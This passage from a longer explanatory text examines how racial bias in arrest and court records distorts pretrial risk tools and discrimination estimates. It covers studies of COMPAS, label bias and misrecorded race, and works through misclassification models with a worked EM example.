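| 40%, 30% | 60%, 45% | 0.5 |

Arnold and colleagues argue that if police are more likely to rearrest Black defendants who have committed a new crime, as in the second row, the true amount of discrimination is larger than their estimate of 4.2 points. But in the third row, where the files miss the same share of failures in both groups and Black defendants truly fail more often, the estimate shows a gap where there is none, just as a regression that controls for a noisy record does. In the fourth row, the two errors partly cancel. The estimate is a lower bound only if the racial difference in detection outweighs the effect of failures that the files miss in both groups.

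The authors checked for racially skewed arrest records by repeating the analysis with different definitions of failure.

| Definition of failure | Average risk, white | Average risk, Black | Equal-risk gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court date or any rearrest | 34.6% | 43.6% | 4.2 |
| Missed court date only | 17.6% | 24.2% | 5.1 |
| Any rearrest only | 23.3% | 31.4% | 5.0 |
| Violent rearrest only | 1.4% | 1.4% | 6.8 |

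They find the second row reassuring because missed court dates depend less on policing. If unequal arrest rates had badly distorted the results, the estimates based on missed dates and on rearrests should differ, but they are nearly identical, which is useful evidence against a large distortion. However, missed dates are also an imperfect record, and under this measure a defendant who attends every hearing but commits burglaries in between counts as a success. The two records could also agree because different errors happen to produce similar gaps.

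Missed court dates are also the only risk that New York judges were supposed to consider, and when risk is measured that way, about three quarters of the 6.8-point gap remains. The figure based on violent rearrest adds little. It equals the uncorrected gap because the estimated risks of violent rearrest are the same for both groups, and its standard error is 14 points.

### The same method applied to algorithms

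Missing outcomes also complicate tests of risk tools, since a developer can't see whether a tool's prediction about a detained person would have been correct. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) used the New York data to measure the racial gap in an algorithm's release recommendations. They trained a machine-learning model on released defendants, gave it no information about race, and set it to recommend release for 73% of people, the same share that judges released.

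The algorithm would release some people whom judges detained, and their outcomes are missing. The researchers therefore drew a second set of lines, for the share of all defendants whom the algorithm would release and who would then fail. Extended to full release, these lines reached 22.6% for white defendants and 21.3% for Black defendants. Dividing these figures by each group's average risk shows that the algorithm recommended release for about 65% of the white defendants who would fail and 49% of the Black defendants who would.

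Overall, the algorithm's equal-risk gap was 7.9 points, nearly twice the judges' 4.2 points at the same release rate and 76% of the algorithm's raw gap of 10.4. A simpler model, similar to a widely used pretrial tool, had a gap of 6.7 points. Using only released defendants would have lowered the 7.9-point estimate by 1.2 points, so in this case missing outcomes had only a small effect on the estimate.

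In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024; published in a journal in 2025 as *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull traced such gaps to the information a tool uses. They built a simple score from 12 facts about the defendant and the case, such as age, charge type and past convictions. Among people with the same recorded outcome, the score was 2.5 points higher on average for Black defendants. Each fact's contribution to this gap is its weight in the score multiplied by the racial difference in that fact among people with the same outcome. For example, if a past felony conviction adds 10 points to a score and is 6 percentage points more common among Black defendants with the same outcome, it adds 0.6 points to the gap.

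Their remedy is to subtract that racial difference from each fact before fitting the score, which removes the gap by construction. The new score also had about 12% less squared error than the conventional one. Nearly all of that improvement came from correcting for missing outcomes, which on its own left the racial gap almost unchanged. Adjusting the facts this way uses race explicitly, and the researchers say its legal standing is unclear.

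The gap was 1.1 points when failure meant a missed court date and 2.4 points when it meant a rearrest. Missed court dates are less common than rearrests, which tends to make scores and gaps smaller, but that probably explains only part of the difference.

The adjusted score has no racial gap among people with the same recorded outcome, but a gap can remain among people who would behave the same way. Suppose Black and white defendants fail equally often, but more of the white defendants' failures go unrecorded. The white defendants with clean records then include more people who failed, and those people tend to have higher scores. If people with clean records have the same average score in both groups, then Black defendants who would not fail still score higher than white defendants who would not.

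## Errors in risk scores, recommendations and recorded race

A risk tool uses police and court records twice. Past arrests, convictions and missed court dates go into the score, and the developer uses later arrests and missed dates to decide how much weight each past record gets. Officials then choose the cut-off between "release" and "detain", and a judge can override the result. Racial differences in the records can affect every step.

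### Past arrests and current charges as inputs

The officer who scores the Norfolk man on the VPRAI takes his criminal history from files that partly reflect where police were looking. In *It's COMPASlicated*, which catalogues faults in pretrial data, Bao, Zhou and colleagues quote Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans who worked on the Philadelphia study of court absences. Mayson learned little from a Black man's three past arrests there, because "Black men were arrested all the time for trivial things", but she saw three arrests as a bad sign in a white man. A tool that adds the same points for each arrest treats the two records as equally risky.

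The current charge has a similar problem. Bao and colleagues note that some tools use the charge police enter at booking, before anyone has reviewed it. If an officer books the Norfolk man for selling drugs and the prosecutor drops that charge a week later, the judge has already seen the higher score. Suppose the charge adds two points, and prosecutors later drop it as unfounded for 30% of the Black defendants and 15% of the white defendants who face it. The unfounded charges then inflate the Black defendants' scores by an average of 0.6 points and the white defendants' by 0.3.

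Some inputs to risk scores depend on how police treat people other than the defendant. COMPAS asks defendants whether there is much crime in their neighbourhood. *Compounding Injustice* (Laufer, 2019), an undergraduate thesis, points out that it also asks about arrests and convictions in the family. Two men with identical records can get different scores because police arrested one man's brother.

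Punishment can also raise a person's later risk scores. Laufer used Philadelphia court dockets and found signs that incarceration led to more convictions later, after controlling for the usual risk factors. This is weak causal evidence because judges may have imprisoned people who were riskier in ways the dockets don't show. If the effect is real, a score that is too high can lead to incarceration, which raises later scores further.

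### Weights learned from biased outcomes

Label bias is a systematic difference between the outcome a tool learns to predict and the outcome that matters. It affects the weights the tool gives its predictors as well as the average score. A past arrest predicts a new one partly because some people keep offending and partly because police keep patrolling the same streets. A developer who has only arrest data cannot separate these two causes.

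*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that adding a predictor can make a tool worse when the tool learns from a proxy such as arrest. For example, adding a defendant's neighbourhood can improve predictions of arrest but worsen predictions of crime. Many developers assume that an extra predictor can't do harm because the fitting procedure will ignore useless information.

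In a hypothetical example, two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 released defendants, and 400 in each will reoffend. Police arrest 60% of the reoffenders in one neighbourhood and 30% in the other. Patrols differed in the same way in the past, so more people in the heavily policed neighbourhood have a prior arrest.

| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants with an earlier arrest | 600 | 250 |
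| Of these, will reoffend | 280 (47%) | 130 (52%) |
| Of these, police will rearrest | 168 (28%) | 39 (16%) |
| Defendants with no earlier arrest | 400 | 750 |
| Of these, will reoffend | 120 (30%) | 270 (36%) |
| Of these, police will rearrest | 72 (18%) | 81 (11%) |

Among people with an earlier arrest, those from the heavily policed neighbourhood are more likely to be rearrested but less likely to reoffend, because it took less offending to get an arrest record there.

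Suppose the court wants to flag 850 people. A tool that uses only earlier arrests flags everyone who has one. Of these people, 410 will reoffend and 207 will be rearrested. A tool that also uses neighbourhood flags 850 people from the heavily policed neighbourhood: the 600 with an earlier arrest and 250 of those without one. Of these, 355 will reoffend and 213 will be rearrested. An evaluator using arrest data would prefer the second tool, although it misses 55 more reoffenders.

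The second tool also distributes mistakes very differently. It wrongly flags 83% of the people in the heavily policed neighbourhood who will not reoffend, and it flags nobody in the other neighbourhood. If most Black defendants live in the heavily policed area, they bear nearly all of these mistakes. The simpler tool is better but still unfair. It wrongly flags 53% of the people who will not reoffend in the heavily policed area and 20% in the other, because leaving out the neighbourhood does not remove the effect of policing on earlier arrests.

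### When dropping a predictor helps

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that leaving a predictor out of a risk tool can reduce the average squared error in predicting the true outcome. This happens when, among people with the same values of all the other predictors, the predictor is related to the recorded outcome and the true outcome in opposite directions, or is unrelated to the true outcome. The result requires the tool's prediction to change linearly with the predictor.

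Their formula for the change in error also gives a broader rule in this straight-line case. Let *c* be the weight that the predictor gets when the developer fits the tool to arrests, and *b* the weight it would get if the developer could fit the tool to true offending. Adding the predictor changes the squared error on true offending by

*c* × (*c* − 2*b*) × (the variance in the predictor that the other predictors don't explain).

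If *c* is positive, adding the predictor does harm whenever *b* is less than half of *c*. Leaving the predictor out gives it a weight of zero, which is better than *c* if the right weight, *b*, is closer to zero than to *c*. So a predictor that is related to crime can still do harm if it is more than twice as strongly related to arrest.

In their own illustration, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues use standardised variables with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Past behaviour and neighbourhood each have an effect of 0.4 on arrests, past and future behaviour have a correlation of 0.4, and neighbourhood can have any effect on behaviour, including none. If it has none, then among people with the same past arrests, the covariance between neighbourhood and future arrests is 0.31, while the covariance between neighbourhood and future offending is −0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = −0.064. The signs differ, so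 the condition holds. With these values, adding neighbourhood cuts the squared error in predicting arrests from 0.95 to 0.84 but raises the squared error in predicting offending from 0.98 to 1.14, which is worse than the error of 1.00 from giving everyone the same average score.

A developer can use the data to check how neighbourhood relates to arrest, but not how it relates to crime. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show this with 25,918 felony cases from arrests in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. They trained two models to predict real rearrests. One used age and number of past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest happened in a heavily policed district. They then simulated each person's offending under a range of assumptions about the effect of neighbourhood. The simpler model predicted offending better if people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely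 to reoffend than others of the same age and record, and the fuller model did better if they were sufficiently more likely to. The test doesn't show which assumption is true of that county.

Police departments could fairly reply that they send officers where crime is high, so neighbourhood may help predict crime. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research from Seattle, where concentrated policing led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same. They also cite a study that measured speeding from mobile phone movements and found that ticketing varied between neighbourhoods with the same amount of speeding. These studies support the claim that policing differs for the same conduct, but they don't settle whether neighbourhood predicts crime among people with the same record.

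The strongest real example comes from medicine, where researchers can observe something close to the true outcome. Health systems choose patients for extra care with a commercial tool that predicts spending instead of illness. White patients tend to spend more than equally sick Black patients. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models of future spending, one with 150 predictors and one with 128 that left out demographics and past spending. They checked both against whether patients had at least three chronic diseases the next year. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model identified more high-need patients and selected more Black patients. They used a synthetic copy of the original records, made to protect privacy.

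### From a score to a decision

Cut-offs can turn a small error in risk scores into a large gap in recommendations. Suppose extra arrests add one point to every Black defendant's score. If the tool recommends detention at a score of 5 or more, it wrongly flags the Black defendants who should have scored 4, perhaps 15% of all Black defendants. If the cut-off is 8, it wrongly flags those who should have scored 7, perhaps only 4%. The same one-point error therefore creates a gap in "detain" recommendations almost four times as large at the lower cut-off.

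Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that models such as COMPAS increase the racial bias already present in the data. A cut-off can do this even if the model has no other fault. For example, if a tool scored people only by their group's rearrest rate, 55% for one group and 40% for another, a cut-off of 50% would flag everyone in the first group and nobody in the second.

Jurisdictions choose different cut-offs. Bao and colleagues cite a study in which the predicted chance of rearrest for "high-risk" people ranged from 10% to 42% across tools. When Cook County, Illinois, adopted the PSA in 2015, the county recommended detention for people with the highest scores, although the tool's guidelines say it should never be used that way. Researchers who combine "detain" recommendations from several places are therefore mixing different levels of risk.

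Judges can then undo or widen a gap. Suppose a tool recommends detention for 40 of 100 Black defendants and 30 of 100 white defendants. If judges release a quarter of the flagged Black defendants and half of the flagged white ones, they detain 30 and 15, and the gap grows from 10 points to 15. Bao and colleagues cite studies suggesting that judges depart from the tool's advice more often for Black defendants, and more often when the advice is to detain. They say the effect on racial gaps in detention isn't yet clear. A judge who overrides the advice more often for Black defendants could be releasing people whose risk the tool overrated or detaining people it cleared, so it is hard to infer the effect on the gap from an overall override rate. Some places give judges less discretion. Kentucky, for example, automatically releases "low-risk" defendants.

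### Faults in the Florida data

ProPublica's COMPAS data became a standard test set for computer scientists who design fairer algorithms. Bao and colleagues argue that it is a poor one. They list four main faults:

- ProPublica counted rearrests over two years, so some of them happened after the original case had closed and were not pretrial failures.
- The follow-up period differs between people with and without a rearrest.
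- The choice of cut-off for "high risk" is arbitrary, and the comparison of error rates between races depends on it.
- The data cover a restricted range of risk scores, which can make a tool look less accurate than it would be among all defendants.

Unequal follow-up can inflate a rearrest rate. Suppose a researcher follows 1,000 people for two years, and 400 are rearrested. Another 1,000 people entered the data later and have only one year of follow-up, in which 250 were rearrested. If the researcher keeps those 250 but drops the other 750 because they lack two full years of follow-up, the rate becomes 650 out of 1,250, or 52% instead of about 40%. If one racial group entered the data later on average, the error would also differ by race.

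These faults matter more when a paper claims that a new algorithm would make courts fairer than when it only demonstrates the algorithm. An algorithm that equalises error rates in the Florida data does so for two-year rearrests at one cut-off, before any judge has reacted to the scores.

### Does COMPAS predict more than youth?

Young people have high rearrest rates, so a score could look accurate mainly by identifying who is young. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, tested whether COMPAS predicts rearrest better than it predicts whether someone is under 25. Coston converted each score on the 1-to-10 scale into a probability of rearrest within two years and a probability of being under 25, then compared the two prediction errors for each person in a separate sample.

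COMPAS failed the test, with a p-value of about 1, so there was no evidence that it predicted rearrest better. It also narrowly failed a test that used race as the unwanted trait, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. The threshold was half the usual 0.05 because Coston was testing two traits. A new model that Coston trained on the same data, using age, sex, charge level and criminal record, also failed the age test.

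Coston calls a failure inconclusive, and the failure on age is even weaker evidence than that suggests. The test measures error by log loss, a penalty that grows as the predicted probability gets further from what happened, and log loss is naturally lower for rarer traits. In the Florida data, about 21% of people were under 25 and about 45% had a rearrest. Predicting those average rates for everyone would give an average log loss of about 0.51 for age and 0.69 for rearrest, a difference of 0.17 before rounding. With the COMPAS scores, the difference was 0.14. The scores improved predictions of rearrest slightly more than predictions of age, yet the test would still have returned a failure. Converting the scores separately for each trait does not remove the advantage that rarer traits have in log loss.

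The AUC is a better guide here because it does not depend on how common a trait is. COMPAS had an AUC of 0.70 for rearrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black, so it separated young defendants from older ones almost as well as it separated people who were rearrested from those who were not. COMPAS may measure more than youth, but these results make a respectable AUC for rearrest weak evidence that a tool detects anything more specific about a person's conduct. Even if COMPAS had clearly passed the test, that would not have shown that it predicts crime, because Coston had to use rearrest as the intended outcome. The data also leave out people who stayed in jail.

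### Who counts as white?

Every estimate of a racial gap also depends on recorded race, which is often a police officer's impression. For *Race and Ethnicity (Mis)measurement in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, Finlay, Luh and Mueller-Smith (2024) read five procedural guides and interviewed seven people who knew how agencies manage these records. They found that jails, prosecutors and courts usually use the race in the arresting officer's report. Court staff rarely check it because they have no legitimate use for it. Correcting it takes formal paperwork, and prosecutors may worry that a defence lawyer will use the correction to argue that police have the wrong person.

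To measure the errors, the researchers linked court and prison records from 2000 to 2019 with the 2000 and 2010 censuses and Social Security data. In the census and Social Security data, race was mostly reported by the person or a family member. The researchers excluded census answers from prisons and jails, which may have come from the agencies' own files. The court data covered ten states, including Virginia. The race in court or prison records differed from the census-based race for 17% of defendants and 10% of prisoners.

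| Census-based group | Share that courts record the same way | Share that prisons record the same way |
|---|---|---|
| White | More than 94% | More than 94% |
| Black | More than 96% | More than 96% |
| Hispanic | 15–16% | 67% |
| American Indian and Alaska Native | 38% | 50% |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | Just over 25% | Just over 25% |

Faulty links between the files don't seem to explain this. The recorded sex matched for at least 98% of people, and Medicaid records, in which applicants usually state their own race, agreed with the census-based race more often than court records did.

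Agencies seldom record a Black defendant as white, so the main problem for a Black–white comparison is that the "white" group contains many Hispanic people. Only 80% to 87% of the people recorded as white were non-Hispanic white in the census-based data. Suppose a court detains 20% of white defendants, 30% of Hispanic defendants and 32% of Black defendants. If 20% of the people recorded as white are Hispanic, the recorded white detention rate is 22%. If 5% of the people recorded as Black are Hispanic, the recorded Black rate is 31.9%. The recorded gap is then 9.9 points, compared with a true gap of 12. The recorded gap would be larger than the true one if the court detained fewer than 16% of Hispanic defendants.

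Finlay and colleagues warn that existing estimates of racial disparities may be too small for this reason. In their own correction of national imprisonment rates, the effect on the disparity depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. For 2018, the correction raised the white rate by 20% and the Black rate by 17% compared with the official figures. If the Black rate was five times the white rate before the correction, the difference between them would grow by about 16%, but the ratio would fall slightly, from 5 to about 4.9. Much of the correction comes from the treatment of multiracial prisoners, not from officers' mistakes. The official method counts far more prisoners as multiracial.

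Self-reported race is not always the better measure, because a judge who treats people unequally reacts to the race he or she perceives. If a man identifies as Hispanic but everyone in the courtroom takes him for white, the race recorded in his file may explain his treatment better than the race he reports to the census.

### Guessing race from a name and address

Auditors sometimes have no record of a person's race and estimate it from the person's name and home area. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) tested this method on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. They assigned each voter the average monthly car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same postal area. Of the voters the method labelled Black, 74% had reported being Black and 22% white.

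If errors in guessed race were unrelated to the outcome, they would mix the groups and shrink the gap between their averages. In the insurance data, the Black–white gap in premiums was 2.66 with reported race. Mixing alone would have reduced it to 1.71, but an auditor using guessed race would have found a gap of 3.42. The method tends to label white people in mostly Black areas as Black, and premiums there were higher.

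The same thing could happen in an audit of detention or rearrest. If police make more arrests in mostly Black areas, white residents of those areas have higher rearrest rates, and an auditor who wrongly labels them Black will exaggerate the racial gap. But the effect probably wouldn't be the same size as in the insurance data, where premiums varied only by area, age and sex, so errors related to area had an unusually strong influence. A court's decision also depends on the person's charge and record.

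### Sound for rearrest, biased for reoffending

A tool can be accurate and calibrated for rearrest but still be a biased measure of crime. Suppose a given score means an 18% chance of rearrest for defendants of every race. If police arrest 60% of Black reoffenders and 45% of white reoffenders, that score corresponds to a 30% chance of reoffending for a Black defendant and a 40% chance for a white defendant. The score would pass a calibration test for rearrest, but a judge who used it to protect the public would hold Black defendants to a stricter standard.

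Saying that the tool was only meant to predict rearrest defends its statistics, but not how courts use them, because courts do not detain people to prevent arrests. Bao and colleagues point out that US case law recognises preventing flight and violent crime as among the few reasons that justify pretrial detention, and outcomes that count any rearrest or any missed court date do not match those reasons well.

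Correcting the error with a different adjustment for each group would require knowing what share of each group's reoffenders police arrest. Developers don't know those shares, and the evidence on arrests makes the direction of the adjustment fairly clear only for drug and traffic offences.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a smaller group of people, even if there are too few to train a tool, and using it to decide which predictors to keep. Where nobody can observe the true outcome, as with most crime, they suggest simulating it under a wide range of plausible assumptions and checking whether the choice of predictors stays the same. They also advise caution with predictors that have no direct connection to risk, since these add little accuracy and can increase disparities. By that standard, a defendant's own recent violence should be easier to justify as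 an input than a brother's arrest.

Developers often have more freedom in choosing a tool's inputs than they use. Bao and colleagues cite research showing that many different models can be about equally accurate overall, and that current circumstances can predict reoffending as well as criminal history does. A developer could therefore test how much accuracy a tool loses without convictions for conduct that is no longer a crime, or without missed court dates from ten years ago. If the loss is small, there is little reason to keep those inputs.

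## How misclassification models estimate error without a correct record

Developers cannot look up the share of reoffenders whom police arrest, but some statistical methods try to estimate it from the faulty records alone. Many come from medicine, where researchers often have to evaluate a diagnostic test without knowing for certain who has the disease. A misclassification model treats true failure as a latent class, a category that nobody observes, and estimates both how common it is and the error rates of the records. Whether this can work depends first on how many unknowns there are and how many separate numbers the data supply.

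### Counting numbers and unknowns

A single yes/no record in one group gives only one number, the recorded rate, which depends on three unknowns: the true rate, the sensitivity and the specificity.

Two records can agree or disagree in four combinations. The shares of these combinations add up to 100%, so only three of them are independent. But each record has its own sensitivity and specificity, so together with the true rate there are five unknowns.

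| Data | Separate numbers | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| One record, one group | 1 | 3 |
| Two records, one group | 3 | 5 |
| Two records, two groups with different error rates | 6 | 10 |
| Two records, two groups with the same error rates | 6 | 6 |
| Three records, one group | 7 | 7 |

The row with six numbers and six unknowns comes from *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980). It shows that if people from two populations with different disease rates all take the same two tests, a researcher can estimate both disease rates and the error rates of both tests. The tests' errors must be independent, so that one test is no more likely to miss a patient whom the other has missed. Each test must also be equally accurate in both populations, as *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* explains. That assumption seems reasonable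 for a blood test in two herds of cattle, but whether police files are equally accurate for Black and white defendants is in dispute.

Suppose a researcher has police files on 1,000 Black and 1,000 white released defendants, and has also interviewed them confidentially about new offences.

| Per 1,000 defendants | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Both records show a new offence | 150 | 80 |
| Only the police file shows one | 150 | 120 |
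| Only the interview shows one | 150 | 120 |
| Neither shows one | 550 | 680 |

At least two explanations reproduce all of these counts, apart from rounding. For simplicity, the police files are assumed to have the same error rates as the interviews.

| | Equal error rates: Black | Equal error rates: white | Equal offending: Black | Equal offending: white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reoffending rate | 40% | 20% | 30% | 30% |
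| Sensitivity of each record | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Specificity of each record | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

A researcher using Hui and Walter's method would report that Black defendants reoffended twice as often. The counts fit just as well if the two groups reoffended equally often, but the records missed a larger share of white reoffenders and wrongly showed reoffending for a larger share of Black defendants who had not reoffended.

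The method also fails if the two populations have the same true rate. With equal error rates, both would then have the same table, leaving three numbers instead of six. The researcher could conclude that there was no gap but could not estimate the true rate or the error rates.

One way around the problem is to compare two counties within each racial group. If Black defendants fail at different rates in the two counties, their records supply six numbers for six unknowns, and the records of white defendants supply another six. The error rates could then differ by race but would have to be the same in both counties, which is a strong assumption about arrest records given how much arrest rates for assault differ between Memphis and Nashville.

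### Records that make the same mistakes

Three independent records would solve the counting problem without any comparison between groups. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* explains that three yes/no results have eight possible combinations, so one population supplies seven numbers for seven unknowns. The model could then estimate separate error rates for each racial group.

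Three records of new offences whose errors are independent are hard to find. A new arrest, a new charge and a new conviction don't qualify, because prosecutors rarely charge someone whom police never found. Even records from different sources can share mistakes. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in data labelling for machine learning, where an ambiguous item can lead several labellers to the same wrong answer.

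In the simplest case, neither record contains false entries, so a single group provides three numbers from which to estimate three unknowns. Suppose 400 of 1,000 defendants reoffend. Police files show 240 of them and interviews reveal 200. If the errors are independent, 120 people appear in both. The researcher sees that the interviews revealed half of the people in the police files, infers that they revealed half of all reoffenders, and doubles the 200 to reach the correct estimate of 400.

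People who commit serious offences may be more likely both to end up in the police files and to mention the offence in an interview. The overlap might then be 160 people instead of 120. Two thirds of all reoffenders would seem to have mentioned an offence in the interviews, and the estimate would fall to 300. If the overlap were 120 among Black defendants and 160 among white defendants, the researcher would report a gap of ten percentage points that did not exist.

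A misclassification model may not determine a single set of error rates even when the data supply as many independent quantities as the model has unknowns. Duan and colleagues describe such a design, with two correlated diagnostic tests in three populations, in which different sets of error rates fitted the data equally well.

### What can take the place of equal error rates

An exclusion restriction is the assumption that a variable affects the true outcome and affects the record only through that outcome. For example, age might affect whether people reoffend, while police catch the same share of reoffenders at every age. With two independent records, each extra age group adds three numbers and only one unknown, its true rate, so age groups can serve as Hui and Walter's two populations within each race. With one record, each age group adds one number and one unknown, so the researcher always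 has two more unknowns than numbers and needs another assumption.

These models usually assume a parametric form, a fixed shape for the relationship between the predictors and the true outcome. Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton (1998) made this assumption for yes/no outcomes in *Misclassification of the dependent variable in a discrete-response setting*. They modified maximum likelihood, the standard method of finding the values that make the observed data most probable, to allow for errors in the outcome.

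If risk follows a logistic curve, an intercept and a slope determine the true rate for every age group. Sensitivity and specificity bring the number of unknowns to four, consistent with Duan and colleagues' requirement that the predictor take four different values. Two predictors also suffice if both affect the outcome and at least one takes three values, as do three yes/no predictors that all affect the outcome.

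This approach infers errors from the shape of the curve. Suppose the recorded failure rate rises with the number of past missed court dates and then levels off at 60%. A logistic curve has to keep rising towards 100%, so the researcher concludes that the records miss 40% of failures. But the recorded rates would look the same if true risk levelled off at 60%, perhaps because people with many missed dates get more help in coming to court. Researchers mostly use logistic curves because they are convenient, and seldom have a theory of pretrial failure that implies risk must follow one.

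A researcher can also use outside information, either by taking the error rates from an audit of a sample of records or by specifying how plausible different rates are in the prior distribution of a Bayesian model.

### A model in which error rates differ by race

In the simplest models with a parametric form, the record has the same sensitivity and specificity for everyone. Hochstedler Webb and Wells let both vary from person to person. They use one logistic equation for the true outcome and two for the record:

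log-odds of a true failure = β₀ + β₁*X*

log-odds of a recorded failure, for someone who failed = γ₀ + γ₁*Z*

log-odds of a recorded failure, for someone who did not fail = δ₀ + δ₁*Z*

*X* stands for predictors of failure, such as past missed court dates, and *Z* for anything that may affect the record, such as race. The equation with γ gives each person's sensitivity, and the one with δ gives one minus the specificity. If *Z* is 1 for Black defendants and 0 for white defendants, sensitivities of 0.60 and 0.45, respectively, correspond to γ₀ = −0.20 and γ₁ = 0.61. Researchers are interested in γ₁ and δ₁ because they measure differential error.

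Hochstedler Webb and Wells argue that the conditions of Duan and colleagues also make this model solvable, although Duan and colleagues assumed that error rates do not vary. The argument holds if race is the only variable in *Z*, because error rates are then constant within each racial group and the conditions apply to each group separately. It is weaker if the same variable belongs in both *X* and *Z*. For example, if police watch people with past arrests more closely, a higher recorded rate among them could mean more offending or better detection, and only the assumed shape of the curves separates the two.

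### One round of the EM algorithm

If the researcher knew who had truly failed, three ordinary logistic regressions would give all the coefficients. The expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm instead assigns each person a probability of having truly failed, fits the regressions with those probabilities, uses the results to update the probabilities, and repeats. Dawid and Skene applied the same idea in 1979 to labels that several raters gave the same items.

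Suppose 500 of 1,000 released defendants have missed court before and 500 have not. The files show a failure for 200 of the first group and 75 of the second. The researcher starts by guessing that 50% of the first group and 20% of the second truly fail, that the sensitivity is 0.70, and that the specificity is 0.95.

Suppose the Norfolk man has missed court before and has no recorded failure this time. Under the starting guess, 50% × 30% = 15% of people with a past missed date fail but have no recorded failure, and 50% × 95% = 47.5% do not fail and have no recorded failure. The chance that he failed is therefore 15 / (15 + 47.5), or 24%. The model does the same calculation for everyone else.

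| Past missed date | Recorded failure | People | Chance that each truly failed | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 200 | 93.3% | 186.7 |
| Yes | No | 300 | 24.0% | 72.0 |
| No | Yes | 75 | 77.8% | 58.3 |
| No | No | 425 | 7.3% | 31.1 |

The researcher then refits the equations as if these expected failures were real. With only one yes/no predictor, this amounts to taking averages:

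- The true failure rate becomes 258.7 / 500 = 51.7% for people with a past missed date and 89.4 / 500 = 17.9% for the others.
- The sensitivity becomes 245 / 348.1 = 0.704, because 245 of the 348.1 expected failures are on record.
- The false records number 275 − 245 = 30 among 651.9 people who did not fail, so the specificity becomes 0.954.

The starting guess implied recorded rates of 37.5% and 18%. The new values imply 38.6% and 16.4%, closer to the actual 40% and 15%. Each further round improves the fit or leaves it unchanged, and the researcher stops when the values settle.

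In this small example, the algorithm's answer would depend on the starting guess, because there are two recorded rates and four unknowns. Perfect records and true rates of 40% and 15% would fit exactly, but so would a sensitivity of 0.50, no false records, and true rates of 80% and 30%. The algorithm's output would not reveal this problem, so the researcher needs to check the conditions for a unique answer separately.

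Hochstedler Webb and Wells tested their model on 500 simulated datasets of 1,000 people, in which the average sensitivity was 84.7% and the average specificity 87.7%. The EM estimate of the main coefficient, β₁, was off by 5% on average. An earlier method that assumes no false records was off by 20%. The EM estimate of the slope in the equation for false records was off by more than 30%, because only about a third of the simulated people truly lacked the outcome and few of them had a false record.

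Hochstedler Webb and Wells generated the simulated data from the same kind of model that they then fitted. The simulations show that the method can recover the right answer when the data follow its equations, but not whether real records follow them.

### Two answers that fit equally well

The records don't show which latent class consists of the people who failed. Swapping the two classes leaves the model's fit unchanged, a problem that statisticians call label switching.

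| | Original answer | Swapped answer |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 40% | 60% |
| Sensitivity | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Recorded rate | 27% | 27% |
| Sensitivity + specificity | 1.55 | 0.45 |

The swapped sensitivity is one minus the original specificity, and the swapped specificity is one minus the original sensitivity. The coefficients in the equation for true failure keep their size but change sign, so a researcher who did not notice the swap could report that past missed court dates lower the risk of failure.

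Hochstedler Webb and Wells choose between the two answers by assuming that sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1 on average. The sums for the two answers add up to 2, so only one answer can qualify unless both sums equal exactly 1. If the algorithm finds the other answer, their software flips the signs and exchanges the two sets of error coefficients. Researchers who fit the model with Bayesian simulation have to check and, if needed, correct each run before combining them, because different runs can settle on different answers and their average would be meaningless.

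The rule uses the average over everyone, so an estimate can satisfy it even if it implies that the records are worse than chance for one racial group. Researchers should therefore check the sum for each group as well.

### When the judge sees the tool's advice

Some researchers treat a risk tool's recommendation and the judge's decision as two imperfect records of whether a defendant would fail. This approach can be used even when the files contain no outcomes, but the two records are not independent, because the judge sees the recommendation before deciding.

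Suppose a tool recommends detention for 300 of 1,000 defendants, and the judge detains 240 of them and 70 of the other 700. The tool might be perfect, with exactly those 300 people going on to fail if released, and the judge might detain 80% of the people who would fail and 10% of the rest. But the tool might also flag people at random, and the judge might detain 80% of those it flags and 10% of the others without knowing anything more about them. Both explanations produce the same counts of agreement and disagreement. Frequent agreement would be evidence that both records were accurate if their errors were independent, but when the judge can follow the tool, the two may agree only because the judge does so.

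Hochstedler Webb and colleagues allow for this by giving the judge a separate detention rate for each combination of true outcome and recommendation. Their model has seven logistic equations: one for true failure, two for the recommendation and four for the judge. Without predictors, each group has seven unknowns and only three numbers to estimate them from. If the judge never saw the recommendation, there would be five unknowns. Even assuming equal error rates in two groups is no longer enough, because that leaves eight unknowns and six numbers.

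The EM algorithm works as before, except that each person's probability now uses both records. Suppose a defendant's history implies a 30% chance of failing, and the tool flags 70% of people who would fail and 10% of the others. If the tool flags this defendant, the estimated chance rises to 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.07), or 75%. Suppose the judge detains 85% of flagged defendants who would fail and 60% of the other flagged defendants. If the judge detains this defendant, the estimate rises only to 81%. If the judge instead detained 80% of both groups, the decision would add no information and the estimate would stay at 75%.

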